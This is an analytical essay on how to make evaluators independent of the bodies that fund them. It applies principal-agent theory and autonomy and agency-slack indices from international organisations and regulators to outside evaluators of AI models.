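# Designing the independence of delegated evaluators from the bodies that fund them

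## The parties to a delegated evaluation and what independence means

A delegated evaluator is a person or body that judges a person, an organisation or a product on behalf of others and reports the result to them. Examples include accountants who audit a company's books, weapons inspectors that the United Nations sends into a country, the evaluation office inside a development bank, and outside groups that test an AI model before its developer releases it. The people who use these reports want an evaluator because they usually cannot check the matter themselves. But the evaluator needs funding, which often comes from the states or companies that its reports may embarrass.

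Keeping evaluators independent of their funders is an old problem in accounting and diplomacy and a fairly new one in AI. In September 2026, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a document pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Whether such an evaluator is independent depends on who the parties are and what each can do to the others.

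### Principals, agents and a car inspection

Suppose a government wants every car to pass an emissions test and licenses private garages to do the testing. Political scientists and economists would call the government the principal, the party that hands a task to another and keeps some means of control. The garage is the agent, the party that carries out the task.

*Delegation under anarchy* (Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, 2006) gives the standard account for international bodies. It defines delegation as a conditional grant of authority that empowers an agent to act on a principal's behalf. The grant is limited in time or scope, and the principal must be able to withdraw it. The US Congress can impeach a president but did not give him his office, so by this definition it is not his principal. If Congress authorises him to write environmental regulations and can later withdraw that authority,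 it is his principal for that task.

A party can have a lot of influence over an agent without being its principal. The car owner chooses and pays the garage, but the government gives it the authority to pass or fail a car. Hawkins and colleagues call such outsiders third parties, and expect them either to lobby the principal or to bypass it and influence the agent directly. Car owners influence garages directly by choosing where to take their business. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a survey of audit systems across industries, cites research in which owners who could choose their inspector chose lenient ones, and were less likely to return to a station that had not reported favourably on their car.

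Hawkins and colleagues also distinguish discretion from autonomy, which everyday talk about independence confuses. Discretion is the part of the contract that sets the agent's goal but leaves it to choose the means. A commander who orders a lieutenant to take a hill gives more discretion than one who orders a frontal assault at noon. Autonomy is the range of independent action that remains after the principal has set up its controls for screening, monitoring and punishing agents. An agent can have plenty of discretion but hardly any autonomy. UN weapons inspectors in Iraq could decide which sites to visit and how to gather evidence, but the United States and other members of the Security Council constantly pressed them for particular results, so they were less independent than their mandate alone would suggest.

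Agency slack is independent action that the principal does not want. Its two main forms are shirking and slippage. An agent shirks when it does as little work as it can, like a garage that signs the certificate without connecting the probe. Slippage occurs when an agent moves the result towards its own preferences, like a garage that tests the car properly, finds that it fails, and passes it anyway to keep the customer.

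Autonomy is therefore the possibility of acting independently, while slack is what an agent actually does with it. Büthe's review of *Delegation and Agency in International Organizations*, the book containing the chapter, defines autonomy more narrowly, as an agent's room to act against its principal's interests. The wider definition works better for evaluators because an inspector needs the same freedom to write a true but unwelcome report as to write a lazy one.

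### Five roles and who holds them

The word "principal" is too coarse for most evaluations because it does not identify who pays. It helps to distinguish five roles: the party that sets the mandate, the party that pays, the party that selects the evaluator, the party being evaluated (the auditee), and the party that relies on the result. One party may hold several of these roles, and the combination shows where the pressure on a report will come from.

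| Role | Car emissions test | International organisation | Audit that an AI developer buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the mandate | Government | Member states, acting together | Developer, through the contract |
| Pays | Car owner | Member states | Developer, in money, computing credits or access |
| Selects the evaluator | Car owner, among licensed garages | Member states | Developer |
| Auditee | Car owner | Often one of the same member states | Developer |
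| Relies on the result | People who breathe the air | Other member states and their citizens | Users, insurers, investors, policymakers and the wider public |

The Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which hears appeals in trade disputes, fits the international column closely. Member states wrote its mandate, fund it, appoint its judges and appear before it as parties. *When Do International Organizations Engage in Agency Slack?* (Heldt, Mello and colleagues, 2022) recounts how several US administrations blocked appointments on the ground that the body had begun to create its own rules. The paper treats the case as typical slippage but also notes another reading, that the Trump administration simply wanted to gridlock the WTO. Slack is hard to measure because governments will often disagree about whether a judge has overstepped or merely ruled against somebody.

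In this map the principal is a group, but its members contribute money individually. A single state usually cannot rewrite the mandate, but it can stop paying, which a designer who treats "the member states" as one party will overlook. When UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, admitted Palestine as a full member in 2011, the United States withheld its contribution, and Heldt and colleagues describe a substantial fall in the agency's budget.

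Citizens who rely on an international report are even further from the evaluator. *Global Health Initiatives and aid effectiveness*, a case study of Uganda, reproduces a chain of delegation in foreign aid that runs from taxpayers to politicians, then to an aid agency, and then to a contractor. If the agency hires a contractor to evaluate one of its own programmes, the taxpayers are principals in theory, but the agency whose work they would want judged stands between them and the evaluator.

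In AI, the division of roles is simpler and worse for the public. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company invites outside assessors and offers to pay all of them. Some decline the money, and OpenAI does not make any payment contingent on the result, which removes the crudest form of pressure. But the company still holds four of the five roles. Hawkins and colleagues would call those who hold the fifth role third parties, because they did not grant the mandate and cannot revoke it.

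Auditors conventionally distinguish a first-party audit, which a company performs on its own products, from a third-party audit by an ostensibly independent outsider, but the label "third-party" does not show who holds which role. Raji and colleagues argue that a third-party audit may be functionally no different from a first-party audit if theauditee selects and pays the auditor and decides the scope and access, and if little follows from the report.

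Refusing a developer's fees helps an evaluator stay independent, but the developer can still support its work in kind. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, says alongside its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments. However, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI give it access to models and free usage. NPR reports that METR has acknowledged that free usage and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with developers.

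One useful test of an evaluator's independence is whether the provider of a resource can withdraw it at will. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to the arrangements behind twelve African AI evaluation projects. A philanthropic grant counts as the evaluator's own for the funded period, because the donor cannot withdraw it at its discretion; a provider's computing credits count only in part. The paper also separates authority over an evaluation's design from authority over the computing power, data, funding and model access it runs on. No evaluator who controlled the design but not the resources was more than partially independent. Part of that result follows from the definition, since the paper counts the ability to keep testing as a component of independence, and twelve projects is a small sample. The distinction is still useful because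 an evaluator with full control over a test's design may be unable to run it again the following year.

### Independence in fact and independence in appearance

Adan and colleagues define independent evaluation as work in which evaluators use their own judgement on methods and interpretation, and communicate their findings, without undue influence from the developer or the infrastructure provider. They also require, as practical conditions, that the evaluator can run and repeat its tests and can keep doing so over time.

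Accountants have long distinguished independence in fact from independence in appearance. An evaluator is independent in fact if nobody's interests have swayed its judgement. It is independent in appearance if a reasonable outsider who knew the arrangements would have no good reason to suspect such influence. Appearance matters because readers of a report can inspect only the arrangements.

METR's (2026) evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model shows how independence in fact can differ from independence in appearance. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. METR reported that it had changed no conclusion, takeaway or tone because of that review, and that both sides informally understood it as a check for confidential material. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended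 on non-public information. METR disclosed this and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. If METR's account is right, its judgement was independent in fact. But readers have only METR's word for it, and an evaluator that had yielded to OpenAI could have written much the same note without the warning.

Business ties raise the same difficulty. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with employee-like access. Accenture has a separate arrangement with Anthropic to promote business use of its AI tools, and NPR found that the two companies' press releases did not address the potential conflict. NPR's account contains no evidence that the tie has altered a finding, but the tie still gives readers reason to distrust the evaluators' reports, and a report they distrust is of little use to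 them even if it is correct.

An office may have an excellent charter but a director who hopes for a job with one of the governments under review. This case is harder to spot than that of an office that acts independently despite a weak charter. It is therefore worth scoring formal independence (what statutes, charters and contracts provide) separately from de facto independence (how independently the body behaves).

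### What a funder can do to a report

A funder seldom needs to touch the text. It has six levers, and any of them can change what readers eventually see.

- Budget: a cut means fewer staff and fewer tests, so the report covers less ground, and the threat of a cut can persuade an evaluator to leave a finding out.
- Appointment: a funder can choose someone lenient, or can leave the post empty, as the United States did at the WTO, so that no report appears.
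- Renewal: an evaluator that wants the next contract has a reason to soften this report. Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, recalls that before the 2008 crash banks paid the agencies that rated their packages of loans, and could take a package to a more compliant competitor if an analyst balked at the top rating.
- Scope: a narrow question can produce a report that is accurate and misleading. One audit of HireVue, a seller of automated job interviews, covered the documentation of just one of its candidate assessments and, as Raji and colleagues note, included no independent evaluation of the company's data or models.
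- Access: an evaluator with too little time or information has to reach weaker conclusions. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, got four business days with OpenAI's Astra model, one fewer than agreed; under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio narrowed its assessment.
- Publication: a funder with a right of approval can delay a report, trim it or bury it. OpenAI's contract excerpts require assessors to submit research publications for written approval.

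Some of these levers are much harder for outsiders to detect than others. A right of approval is written into a contract, which an outsider may be able to read. Control over renewal may leave no evidence, because the evaluator can adjust its report before anyone asks. This is a reason to be wary of a reform that deals with only one lever. Anthropic has sorted its outside evaluators into three tiers, and Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that only those in the lowest tier need Anthropic's approval to publish. METR, the only evaluator in the top tier, must accept redactions in narrow categories fixed beforehand, but may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified. Anthropic has given up real control over publication, but it still decides which evaluators get access.

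### Free from the payer, answerable to the reader

Evaluators should be subject to some outside control, because they too shirk and are sometimes wrong. Heldt and colleagues recount that after a UN inspection unit reported in 1993 that the World Health Organization was falling short in its work on local health systems, member states froze the WHO's regular budget and major donors cut their funding. Whether or not that response was justified, somebody had to be able to respond. Readers of evaluations should likewise not want an evaluator so independent that no one can correct it.

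Closer monitoring and firmer sanctions are the usual remedy for slack, but they work only if the right party controls them. When an AI developer buys its own audit, the developer is the principal and may not want a harsh, accurate finding. Such a finding would then fit the textbook definition of slack, independent action that the principal does not want, even though it is what the public needs from the audit. Tighter control by the developer would remove this slack but make the report less useful to the public.

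An evaluator must be independent of the party that pays it but accountable to the people who rely on its findings. The auditee must not be able to punish an unwelcome finding, and someone acting for the readers must be able to punish bad work. Car inspection meets only the second condition, because the government can withdraw a garage's licence but the car's owner still chooses and pays the garage. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for a similar check on AI auditors, by a body that would audit them and could revoke their accreditation.

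A government does not perfectly represent the public either. In an international organisation it may be the auditee, and at home it may have its own reasons to want a particular verdict. It is safer for the overseer to hold the evaluator accountable for its methods, effort and errors, but to have no say in the verdict. This separation is not always easy to maintain, because someone who objects to the result can present the objection as a complaint about method.

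The design work is best done in a fixed order. The first step is to map the roles, because a safeguard that protects one body can do nothing for another. The second is to measure how much freedom the evaluator has, on paper and in practice. Funding comes next, including who selects and pays an outside auditor, since an evaluator that fears for its income will hesitate to use its other protections. The fourth step is to decide who appoints the evaluator's people, for how long, and who can remove them. The fifth is to protect the evaluator's access, choice of method and right to publish. The last is to have someone other than the auditee test whether the evaluator's reports are true.

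## Measuring a body's formal and actual autonomy

Political scientists usually measure a body's autonomy from its statute, staff rules and budget. They assign a score to each possible answer to questions such as how long the head serves or who supplies the money, then combine the scores into an index. A designer can use the index to compare two bodies or follow one over several decades. But researchers define autonomy differently, and the index depends on the definition they choose.

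Hawkins and colleagues define autonomy as whatever freedom the principal's controls leave a body. Brown (2009), in *Measuring Delegation*, treats agency slack as a more negative term for the same thing. Bauer, Eckhard and colleagues, in *Means of Bureaucratic Influence*, add that a body must be able to form its own preferences before it can act on them. Cortell and Peterson (2021) reserve the word "autonomy" for outcomes that states did not intend. Suppose a group of states orders an inspectorate to publish whatever it finds, and it publishes something that embarrasses them all. Hawkins and colleagues would say it had used its autonomy, while Cortell and Peterson might say it had shown none, because the states had asked for this. The meaning of "highly autonomous" therefore depends on which definition the writer is using.

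### Counting the powers that states hand over

Haftel and Thompson (2006), in *The Independence of International Organizations*, collected data on regional integration arrangements, which are agreements among states in a region to link their economies. They used regression analysis to test explanations for why some are more independent than others.

Brown's scale is meant for any relationship between a principal and an agent. He measures delegation, which he defines by the services an agent provides and by the resources and autonomy it has to provide them. He scores ten items and adds up the points:

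- Services: bargaining over rules (0 to 4), monitoring (0 to 7), judging compliance (0 to 3) and enforcement (0 to 5).
- Autonomy: choosing staff (0 to 3), finance (0 to 6), freedom from members' day-to-day control (0 to 2) and how firmly the treaty binds the states (0 to 7).
- Size: one point per 1,000 staff, and a quarter of a point for each millionth of world GDP in the administrative budget.

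The monitoring item is the most useful one for an evaluator. An agent earns one point each for choosing when, where and how intrusively to inspect, and another for doing its own data analysis. It earns more if it can launch a special investigation without a state's request.

Brown tried the scale on two organisations. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, scored 16.85 points in 1958, 20.60 in 1970 and 28.65 in 1998. Much of the growth came from real inspection powers. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 let the agency make special inspections at its own discretion. After the discovery in 1991 that the IAEA had missed a covert Iraqi nuclear programme, the agency gained wider access and could use information from outside its inspections. Brown also found that the agency's authority grew as the United States' share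 of world power shrank, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that international bodies gain and lose authority with the power of their strongest members.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, rose from 11.36 points in 1948 to 27.46 in 2005. Between 1978 and 2005, its score on the eight items about powers and autonomy barely rose, and almost all of the increase in its total came from a larger budget and more staff. Because the total adds all the items together, a reader who took it as a measure of independence would wrongly conclude that the IMF had become much freer over that period.

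Anyone who borrows the scores should also recheck the arithmetic. Brown gives the IMF a total of 19.71 for 1978, but the ten entries add up to 21.71. One item also appears to be scored in reverse. Brown reasons that an agent is less autonomous when its principals can easily change its course, yet he gives the IAEA 0.82 points in 1958 because as few as 18% of its members could force a change. By that reasoning, 0.18 would make more sense. The difference barely affects the total, but it would matter to someone using that item alone.

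Member states can give up control in two ways. *Delegation and pooling in international organizations* (Hooghe and Marks, 2014) distinguishes delegation, in which states hand authority to an international agent, from pooling, in which they decide together and may lose their individual vetoes. Hooghe and Marks's dataset in *Measuring International Authority* (2016) separates the two, scoring 76 organisations on 34 items for 1950 to 2010. A designer needs to consider both, because if the states that oversee an inspectorate decide by majority, a single state with something to hide cannot block a report, even where the inspectors have few powers.

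### Forming a view and acting on it

Brown's items mostly concern what an agent may do, whereas Bauer and Ege (2016) examine the structures inside the secretariat that give staff the capacity to behave autonomously. Ege (2017), in *Comparing the autonomy of international public administrations*, distinguishes autonomy of will, the ability to develop preferences, from autonomy of action, the capacity to turn those preferences into action. An evaluator needs autonomy of will to reach its own verdict and autonomy of action to act on it.

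The index has eight indicators, four for formal autonomy and four for actual autonomy. Each runs from 0 to 1, and the score is their unweighted sum. Bauer, Ege and Wagner (2017), in *Konzeptualisierung und Vergleich der Autonomie internationaler Verwaltungen*, applied the indicators to 20 secretariats, using public documents and staff statistics that they collected between 2012 and 2014.

| Indicator | What raises the score | Examples |
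|---|---|---|
| Similar staff (will) | The ten largest nationalities make up more of the staff | 35% at UNESCO, 84% at the OECD |
| Permanent staff (will) | More people hold open-ended contracts | None at the OSCE, a European security body; about 90% at the International Maritime Organization |
| Independent leadership (will) | More of the last five heads came from inside | Four of five at the UN's food agency, the FAO |
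| Research capacity (will) | A research unit sits directly below the head | WHO, IMF |
| Agenda power (action) | The head drafts the agenda and nobody can strike items before the meeting | WHO, OECD |
| Sanctions (action) | The body can do more than criticise a member | The UN scores 1, the OECD 0 |
| Staff numbers (action) | More staff work in each policy field | The European Central Bank has 1,600 in one field and scores 1; the FAO has 3,000 across seven and scores 0 |
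| Source of money (action) | Own income scores 1, compulsory contributions 0.5, voluntary ones 0 | The World Bank scores 1, the WHO 0 |

The World Bank scored highest on autonomy of action and in the middle on autonomy of will. The WHO had the strongest structures for forming its own views but very little cohesion among its staff. Bauer, Ege and Wagner hypothesize that this combination may help explain the WHO's slow and badly coordinated response to Ebola in 2014. Secretariats tended to be strong on either cohesion or the capacity to form distinct views, but seldom on both.

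Some of these indicators work poorly for evaluators. A head promoted from within may defend a secretariat against governments, but an insider is a liability as head of an office that evaluates that secretariat. Staff with similar backgrounds may act together more easily, but an inspectorate that draws most of its staff from ten countries will have trouble convincing other countries that it is fair.

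The two indices also score voluntary funding differently. Brown awards an extra point to an organisation that may accept voluntary contributions as well as compulsory ones, because it has another source of funds. The secretariat index gives zero to an organisation that relies mainly on voluntary contributions, because donors can attach conditions or stop paying. Both judgements are reasonable for the organisations each index was designed to measure. But Brown's extra point is dangerous when applied to an evaluator, because the voluntary contributor may be the body being evaluated.

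### National regulators and the problem of weights

Researchers who study national regulators, such as telecoms or food safety authorities, adapted their way of measuring independence from work on central banks. Economists had long scored central banks on statutory rules about board appointments, budgets and approval of decisions, according to Gilardi and Maggetti's *The independence of regulatory authorities*. Gilardi's *Policy credibility and delegation to independent regulatory agencies* (2002) introduced a similar index for other regulators. The index measures formal independence from elected politicians, with 21 items in five groups: the agency's head (six items), its board (six), its relations with government and parliament (four), its financial and organisational autonomy (four), and whether it alone regulates its sector (one).

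Each answer gets a score from 0 to 1, in equal steps. A law gets 1 if it forbids reappointment, 0.5 if it allows it once, and 0 if it allows it repeatedly. Gilardi averages the items within each group and then averages the five groups. Gilardi (2005) applied the index to 106 regulators in 17 European countries and found that economic regulators, particularly those for utilities, were more formally independent than social regulators.

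Averaging the groups is a choice about weights, because it makes some items count much more than others. The six items on the agency's head share a fifth of the total, so each counts for a thirtieth. Whether the agency alone regulates its sector is the only item in its group, so it counts for a fifth, six times as much as the length of the head's term.

Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Measuring the formal independence of regulatory agencies*, tried to derive the weights from data. They surveyed regulators around the world about their legal rules and used the answers from 175 of them. They criticized some existing indices for counting an agency with more powers as more independent, since an agency can use narrow powers freely or broad ones under orders. They also objected that many indices score a law's silence as low independence, although a legislature that takes independence for granted may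 see no need to forbid a minister from sitting on the board. Finally, they considered equal steps between answers a guess, because the harm to independence may come mainly from allowing any reappointment, with a third term adding little.

Their alternative comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to work out which questions reveal most about a student. Hanretty and Koop treat the regulator as the student, each legal rule as a question, and formal independence as the ability that nobody can observe directly. In symbols, regulator i's underlying response to item j is

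x*ᵢⱼ = αⱼ + βⱼθᵢ + εᵢⱼ

Here θ is the regulator's formal independence, α is how demanding the item is, β is how closely the item tracks independence, and ε is random error. Each time x* rises past a threshold, the regulator moves to the next higher answer, such as from a five-year term to a six-year one. Researchers estimate the thresholds together with the other parameters, so the thresholds need not be evenly spaced. An item with a β near zero provides almost no information about independence.

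Four items failed this test: who appoints the board, who appoints the chief executive, whether the agency must report to the legislature, and whether it alone regulates its sector. The last item made up a fifth of Gilardi's total. The term of board members was the most informative single item. Only very independent agencies had control over their internal organisation or a term of more than six years for their head. Having no explicit rule on dismissal was compatible with more independence than having a weak one, so a scorer should record the absence of a rule as missing information, not as a zero.

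Hanretty and Koop's weights are good for comparing laws, but they do not rank safeguards by how well they work. Their method finds rules that tend to appear together in statutes. If strong and weak laws alike let the government appoint the board, the appointment item will not help to tell them apart, but a government can still use the power to pick a friend. Hanretty and Koop acknowledge that appointment may affect actual independence even if it is unrelated to formal independence.

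### Scoring two invented evaluators

Alder and Birch are two hypothetical bodies that inspect dams. Alder is an international inspectorate with a strong charter, and Birch is a small institute that depends on a foundation grant. Each body scores 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of eight items.

| Item | Alder | Score | Birch | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head's term | Seven years | 1 | Four years | 0.5 |
| Reappointment | Forbidden | 1 | Allowed once | 0.5 |
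| Removal of the head | Only for serious misconduct | 1 | For any reason the board gives in writing | 0.5 |
| Money | Assessed contributions | 0.5 | Three-year grant | 0.5 |
| Staff | Hires all its own | 1 | Borrows some from dam operators | 0.5 |
| Choice of target and method | Chooses the dams, but member states fix the method | 0.5 | Chooses both | 1 |
| Access | Documents, but no interviews | 0.5 | Documents, but no interviews | 0.5 |
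| Publication | Member states must approve | 0 | Decides for itself | 1 |
| **Sum** | | **5.5** | | **5.0** |

With equal weights, Alder wins by half a point. A scorer who gave Alder's seven-year term 0.5 would have produced a tie. Changing the weights affects the result more than that single coding decision does.

| Rule | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| First five items only, averaged | 0.90 | 0.50 |
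| All eight items, equal weights | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Last three items count double | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Lowest single item | 0 | 0.5 |

The first rule resembles an ordinary index of regulators, with its questions about the head, the money and the organisation, and it puts Alder far ahead. Birch leads when the three items about the inspection itself count double. If each of those three items has a weight of w and every other item has a weight of 1, Alder's weighted sum is 4.5 + w and Birch's is 2.5 + 2.5w. The sums are equal when w is 4/3, and Birch leads at any higher weight. Nobody has evidence precise enough to say whether publication deserves a weight of 1.2 or 1.5.

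The last rule does not add scores at all. A sum lets a seven-year term make up for a veto over publication, which is usually wrong for an evaluator. If the member states suppress Alder's report, the job security of Alder's director does not help the people living below the dam. It is better to treat a few items as minimum requirements, publish the score on every item next to the total, and try several sets of weights. If the ranking changes under weights that reasonable people might choose, the conclusion should be that the two bodies have different strengths.

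### What an evaluator needs that the indices leave out

The most serious omission is the right to publish. Brown even gives an agent a point if it may withhold information about compliance from its principals. The IMF earned that point, and for decades it also kept its reports on individual countries from the public because governments said they would not otherwise discuss their problems frankly. Such secrecy may help a lender, and it can help an inspector obtain commercial data, but it does not help citizens find out what the inspector found.

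Control over targets and methods, together with access, should come next. Brown's monitoring points cover these better than the other indices do, and a designer could use them alone. The security of the evaluator's income and of its head's job matters because a funder can use either to punish the evaluator for a report. Staff numbers and the power to impose sanctions matter less. An evaluator needs enough people to do the work, but it can be independent without the power to punish, and it may be easier to trust if somebody else decides the penalty.

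The indices also tend to measure independence from the wrong party for a commercial audit. Hanretty and Koop deliberately measure only independence from politicians, not from the regulated industry. An auditor of AI developers might score well on every question about ministers while depending on one developer for most of its income. The secretariat index records the largest type of funding but not the number of payers, so thirty small donors and one large one get the same score. Rixen and Linder's *The Independence of International Institutions* proposes an indicator that also covers private institutions and informal networks, and applies it to global financial regulation. Even so, anyone scoring a paid auditor has to add items on who the auditee is, what share of the auditor's income it supplies, and whether it can drop the auditor.

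### On paper and in practice

All of this concerns rules, but a body can have more or less autonomy in practice than its rules give it. The IMF has experienced both. In its first years, governments wanting a loan would sound out the United States before they approached the Fund, so the staff had less say than the Fund's charter suggested. The staff later gained influence, little of it through legal changes. The Fund established in the early 1950s that it could attach conditions to loans, but according to Brown, this practice had no legal status until an amendment in 1969. By the 1980s, loan programmes had become so complicated that the Executive Board almost never amended the staff's proposals.

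Lall's 2017 work on international organisations distinguishes the policy autonomy a body has in practice from what its formal design provides. Maggetti, a political scientist who studies regulators, assessed the actual independence of 16 West European agencies, and Hanretty and Koop compared his results with the agencies' formal scores. The correlation was 0.23 for Gilardi's index and 0.34 for their own, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Even at 0.34, formal rules would account for only about 12% of the variation in practice, and with so few agencies neither correlation is statistically significant. Maggetti concluded that formal independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for actual independence. Later work by Hanretty and Koop, cited by Bauer and colleagues, found that statutory autonomy is an important determinant of it. The disagreement is unresolved, but none of this evidence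 would justify judging a body by its statute alone.

One reason for the gap is that rules and habits have different origins. States write the rules to suit their own interests, and old rules tend to persist. Habits come from the staff's training, from the colleagues they learn from, and from whether they think their organisation is under threat. Bauer and colleagues tested how closely rules and habits match in nine secretariats. They measured the rules with the eight-indicator index. To measure habits, they interviewed 124 people between 2015 and 2017 and scored nine activities, such as whether staff look for new problems to raise and whether they make strategic use of their formal powers. Secretariats that score high on these activities have what they call an entrepreneurial style, and those that score low have a servant style.

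The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, had weak formal autonomy but an entrepreneurial style. One official said it depended on money from some twenty countries. Others said they were not afraid of conflict with governments and put their mandate first. The International Labour Organization, UNESCO and the OECD had fairly strong formal autonomy, but their staff mostly waited for requests. An OECD official described handing over a report and never coming back to it. Only the IMF was clearly strong on both formal autonomy and entrepreneurship, and no secretariat was clearly weak on both. Bauer and colleagues suggest that a formally weak secretariat may become entrepreneurial to justify its existence.

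UNHCR's example should not reassure designers of a weak evaluator. Its officials described working behind the scenes and criticising a government in public only after everything else had failed. That may be a sensible way to protect refugees, but an evaluator that did the same would fail the people who rely on its reports. The nine secretariats in the study are also not a representative sample, the scores for style rest on what staff said about themselves, and Bauer and colleagues measured only the potential for influence.

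A practical way to deal with the gap between formal and actual autonomy is to score every item twice, once from the charter and once from the record. For Alder's head, the first score would come from the seven-year term and the second from whether past heads served all seven years. For publication, a scorer would compare the written right with the dates on which reports were finished and released, and would look for findings that hurt the largest payer. A new body will have almost no record to score. An old one may have a clean record only because no payer has yet had much to lose from its findings, so the most informative cases are those in which a payer badly wanted a different result. Whether the principal wanted a particular act of independence is a separate question that needs different indicators.

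## Measuring agency slack and separating it from wanted independence

Agency slack is harder to measure than autonomy because it depends on what the principal wanted as well as what the agent did, and because agents can hide their shortcuts. Researchers can compare a principal's stated wishes with what the agent later does, but few organisations have members who state their wishes clearly enough. Researchers comparing many organisations therefore look at what principals do when they seem displeased.

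### Inferring slack from the principal's reaction

The idea comes from research on the US Congress. In *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?*, Weingast and Moran (1983) tested whether the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection law, acts independently of Congress or Congress controls its decisions. The two accounts are hard to tell apart because both predict that Congress will seldom intervene. Weingast and Moran had pointed out a year earlier, in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy*, that Congress would hold few hearings about an agency it neglected, but also few about one that already did what it wanted.

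Visible punishment is easier to find but can also mislead. In the 1970s the FTC sued large oil and cereal companies and tried to restrict advertising aimed at children. The Senate attacked the agency in hearings in 1979, and over the next two years Congress halted several of its projects and curbed its powers. Many people concluded that the FTC had been out of Congress's control and that Congress had finally stopped it.

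Weingast and Moran found that the overseers had changed more than the agency had. After the 1976 election, only two of the six members of the Senate subcommittee that oversaw the FTC had served on it the year before. Between 1977 and 1979 the subcommittee's average rating from Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal lobby group, fell from 57 to 26, while the whole Senate's fell only from 46 to 38. From 1964 to 1976 the FTC's choice of cases had closely followed the subcommittee's preferences, so the new members punished it for doing what the old ones had wanted. A sanction is therefore weak evidence that an agent has misbehaved, even though it is good evidence that the principal is unhappy.

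### Four signs and a score

Heldt and colleagues applied the indirect approach to the United Nations. They look for four signs that member states have spent extra resources on controlling an organisation or have punished it:

- The members hire a new agent to evaluate it.
- They set up a committee to monitor it.
- They cut its budget.
- They reduce its staff.

An organisation with none of these signs scores 0 for slack. One sign gives 0.3, two give 0.7, and three or more give 1. A sign can count twice if an inspection report discusses it at length, and the coders ignore any sign whose scope is unclear.

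The data come from 23 management reviews by the UN Joint Inspection Unit, an outside oversight body for 28 UN entities. The reviews cover sixteen institutions but provide seventeen cases, because the World Tourism Organization is counted both before and after a major reorganisation. Two people coded each report independently, and the five-person research team settled their disagreements.

| Organisation | New evaluator | Committee | Budget cut | Staff cut | Sum | Slack score |
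|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| International Labour Organization (ILO) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.7 |
| World Health Organization (WHO) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.7 |
| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

UNCTAD, which researches trade and development and advises poorer countries, gets the highest score. The inspection report described mismanagement and a secretariat that had gained leverage because member states had lost interest. Voluntary contributions had fallen from $36.8 million in 2007 to $30.7 million in 2010. ICAO, which sets standards for air travel, gets the lowest score. The inspectors had recommended bringing in an outside auditor, but the coders found no evidence of earlier outside evaluations, a new committee or cuts.

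Double counting matters for these scores. Heldt and colleagues write that a full score requires three signs, but UNCTAD and the World Tourism Organization before its reorganisation each reach it with only two. The ILO scores 0.7 with one sign. The WHO scores zero for budget cuts even though the paper describes a budget freeze there in the 1990s, presumably because the earliest coded report dates from 1999.

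### Two paths to slack

To find out which kinds of organisation slack, Heldt and colleagues used qualitative comparative analysis (QCA). The method suits a set of cases that is too small for ordinary statistics but too large for detailed case studies. It identifies combinations of conditions that go with an outcome, and it allows for several routes to the same result. Each organisation gets a score from 0 to 1 on four conditions:

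- Staffing rules that favour the agent. The secretariat recruits by competition, extends contracts itself or hires consultants without donors' earmarked money. The Universal Postal Union scores 1. UNOPS, which runs projects for other bodies and has few permanent staff, scores 0.
- Wide access for third parties, such as campaign groups, unions and companies. The ILO scores 1 because unions and employers help to decide its budget. The International Maritime Organization scores 0.
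- Extensive delegation inside the organisation, which lets its head blame subordinates. The World Food Programme scores 1, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose head keeps tight control, scores 0.
- A vague mandate. UNESCO scores 1 for its very broad aims in education, science and culture. The International Telecommunication Union, with specific duties such as allocating radio frequencies, scores 0.

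If each condition is either mostly present or mostly absent, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible combinations, and the seventeen cases fall into ten of them. The next step is to check how consistently each combination goes with slack:

consistency = Σ min(xᵢ, yᵢ) / Σ xᵢ

Here xᵢ is how well organisation i fits the combination and yᵢ is its slack score. The result is 1 if no organisation's fit exceeds its slack score. Heldt and colleagues kept the five combinations that scored at least 0.90 and removed conditions that made no difference. For example, UNESCO has all four conditions, while UNCTAD has all except wide access. Both organisations slack, so wide access is unnecessary when the other three conditions are present.

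This leaves two paths to slack. The first combines staffing rules that favour the agent with wide access for third parties, and it covers the ILO, the WHO and five other cases. The second combines such staffing rules with extensive internal delegation and a vague mandate, and it covers UNCTAD, UNESCO and the World Intellectual Property Organization. UNESCO is on both paths, so together they cover nine of the eleven cases with a slack score above 0.5.

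Staffing rules that favour the agent appear in both paths and are almost a necessary condition. To test necessity, researchers divide by Σ yᵢ instead of Σ xᵢ, which gives 9.1/10.7, or 0.85, below the conventional threshold of 0.90. Ten of the eleven slacking cases had such rules, compared with one of the other six.

This complicates the design of an evaluator, because professional staff whom governments did not pick are a standard protection for its independence. Such staff develop views of their own, while officials on loan from a government are likely to put that government first. The same protection can therefore produce both slack and honest reports. The staffing score also combines good protections with bad ones. The Universal Postal Union scored 1 partly because its head made political appointments and promoted people without oversight. A designer can use competitive recruitment without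 giving the head those powers.

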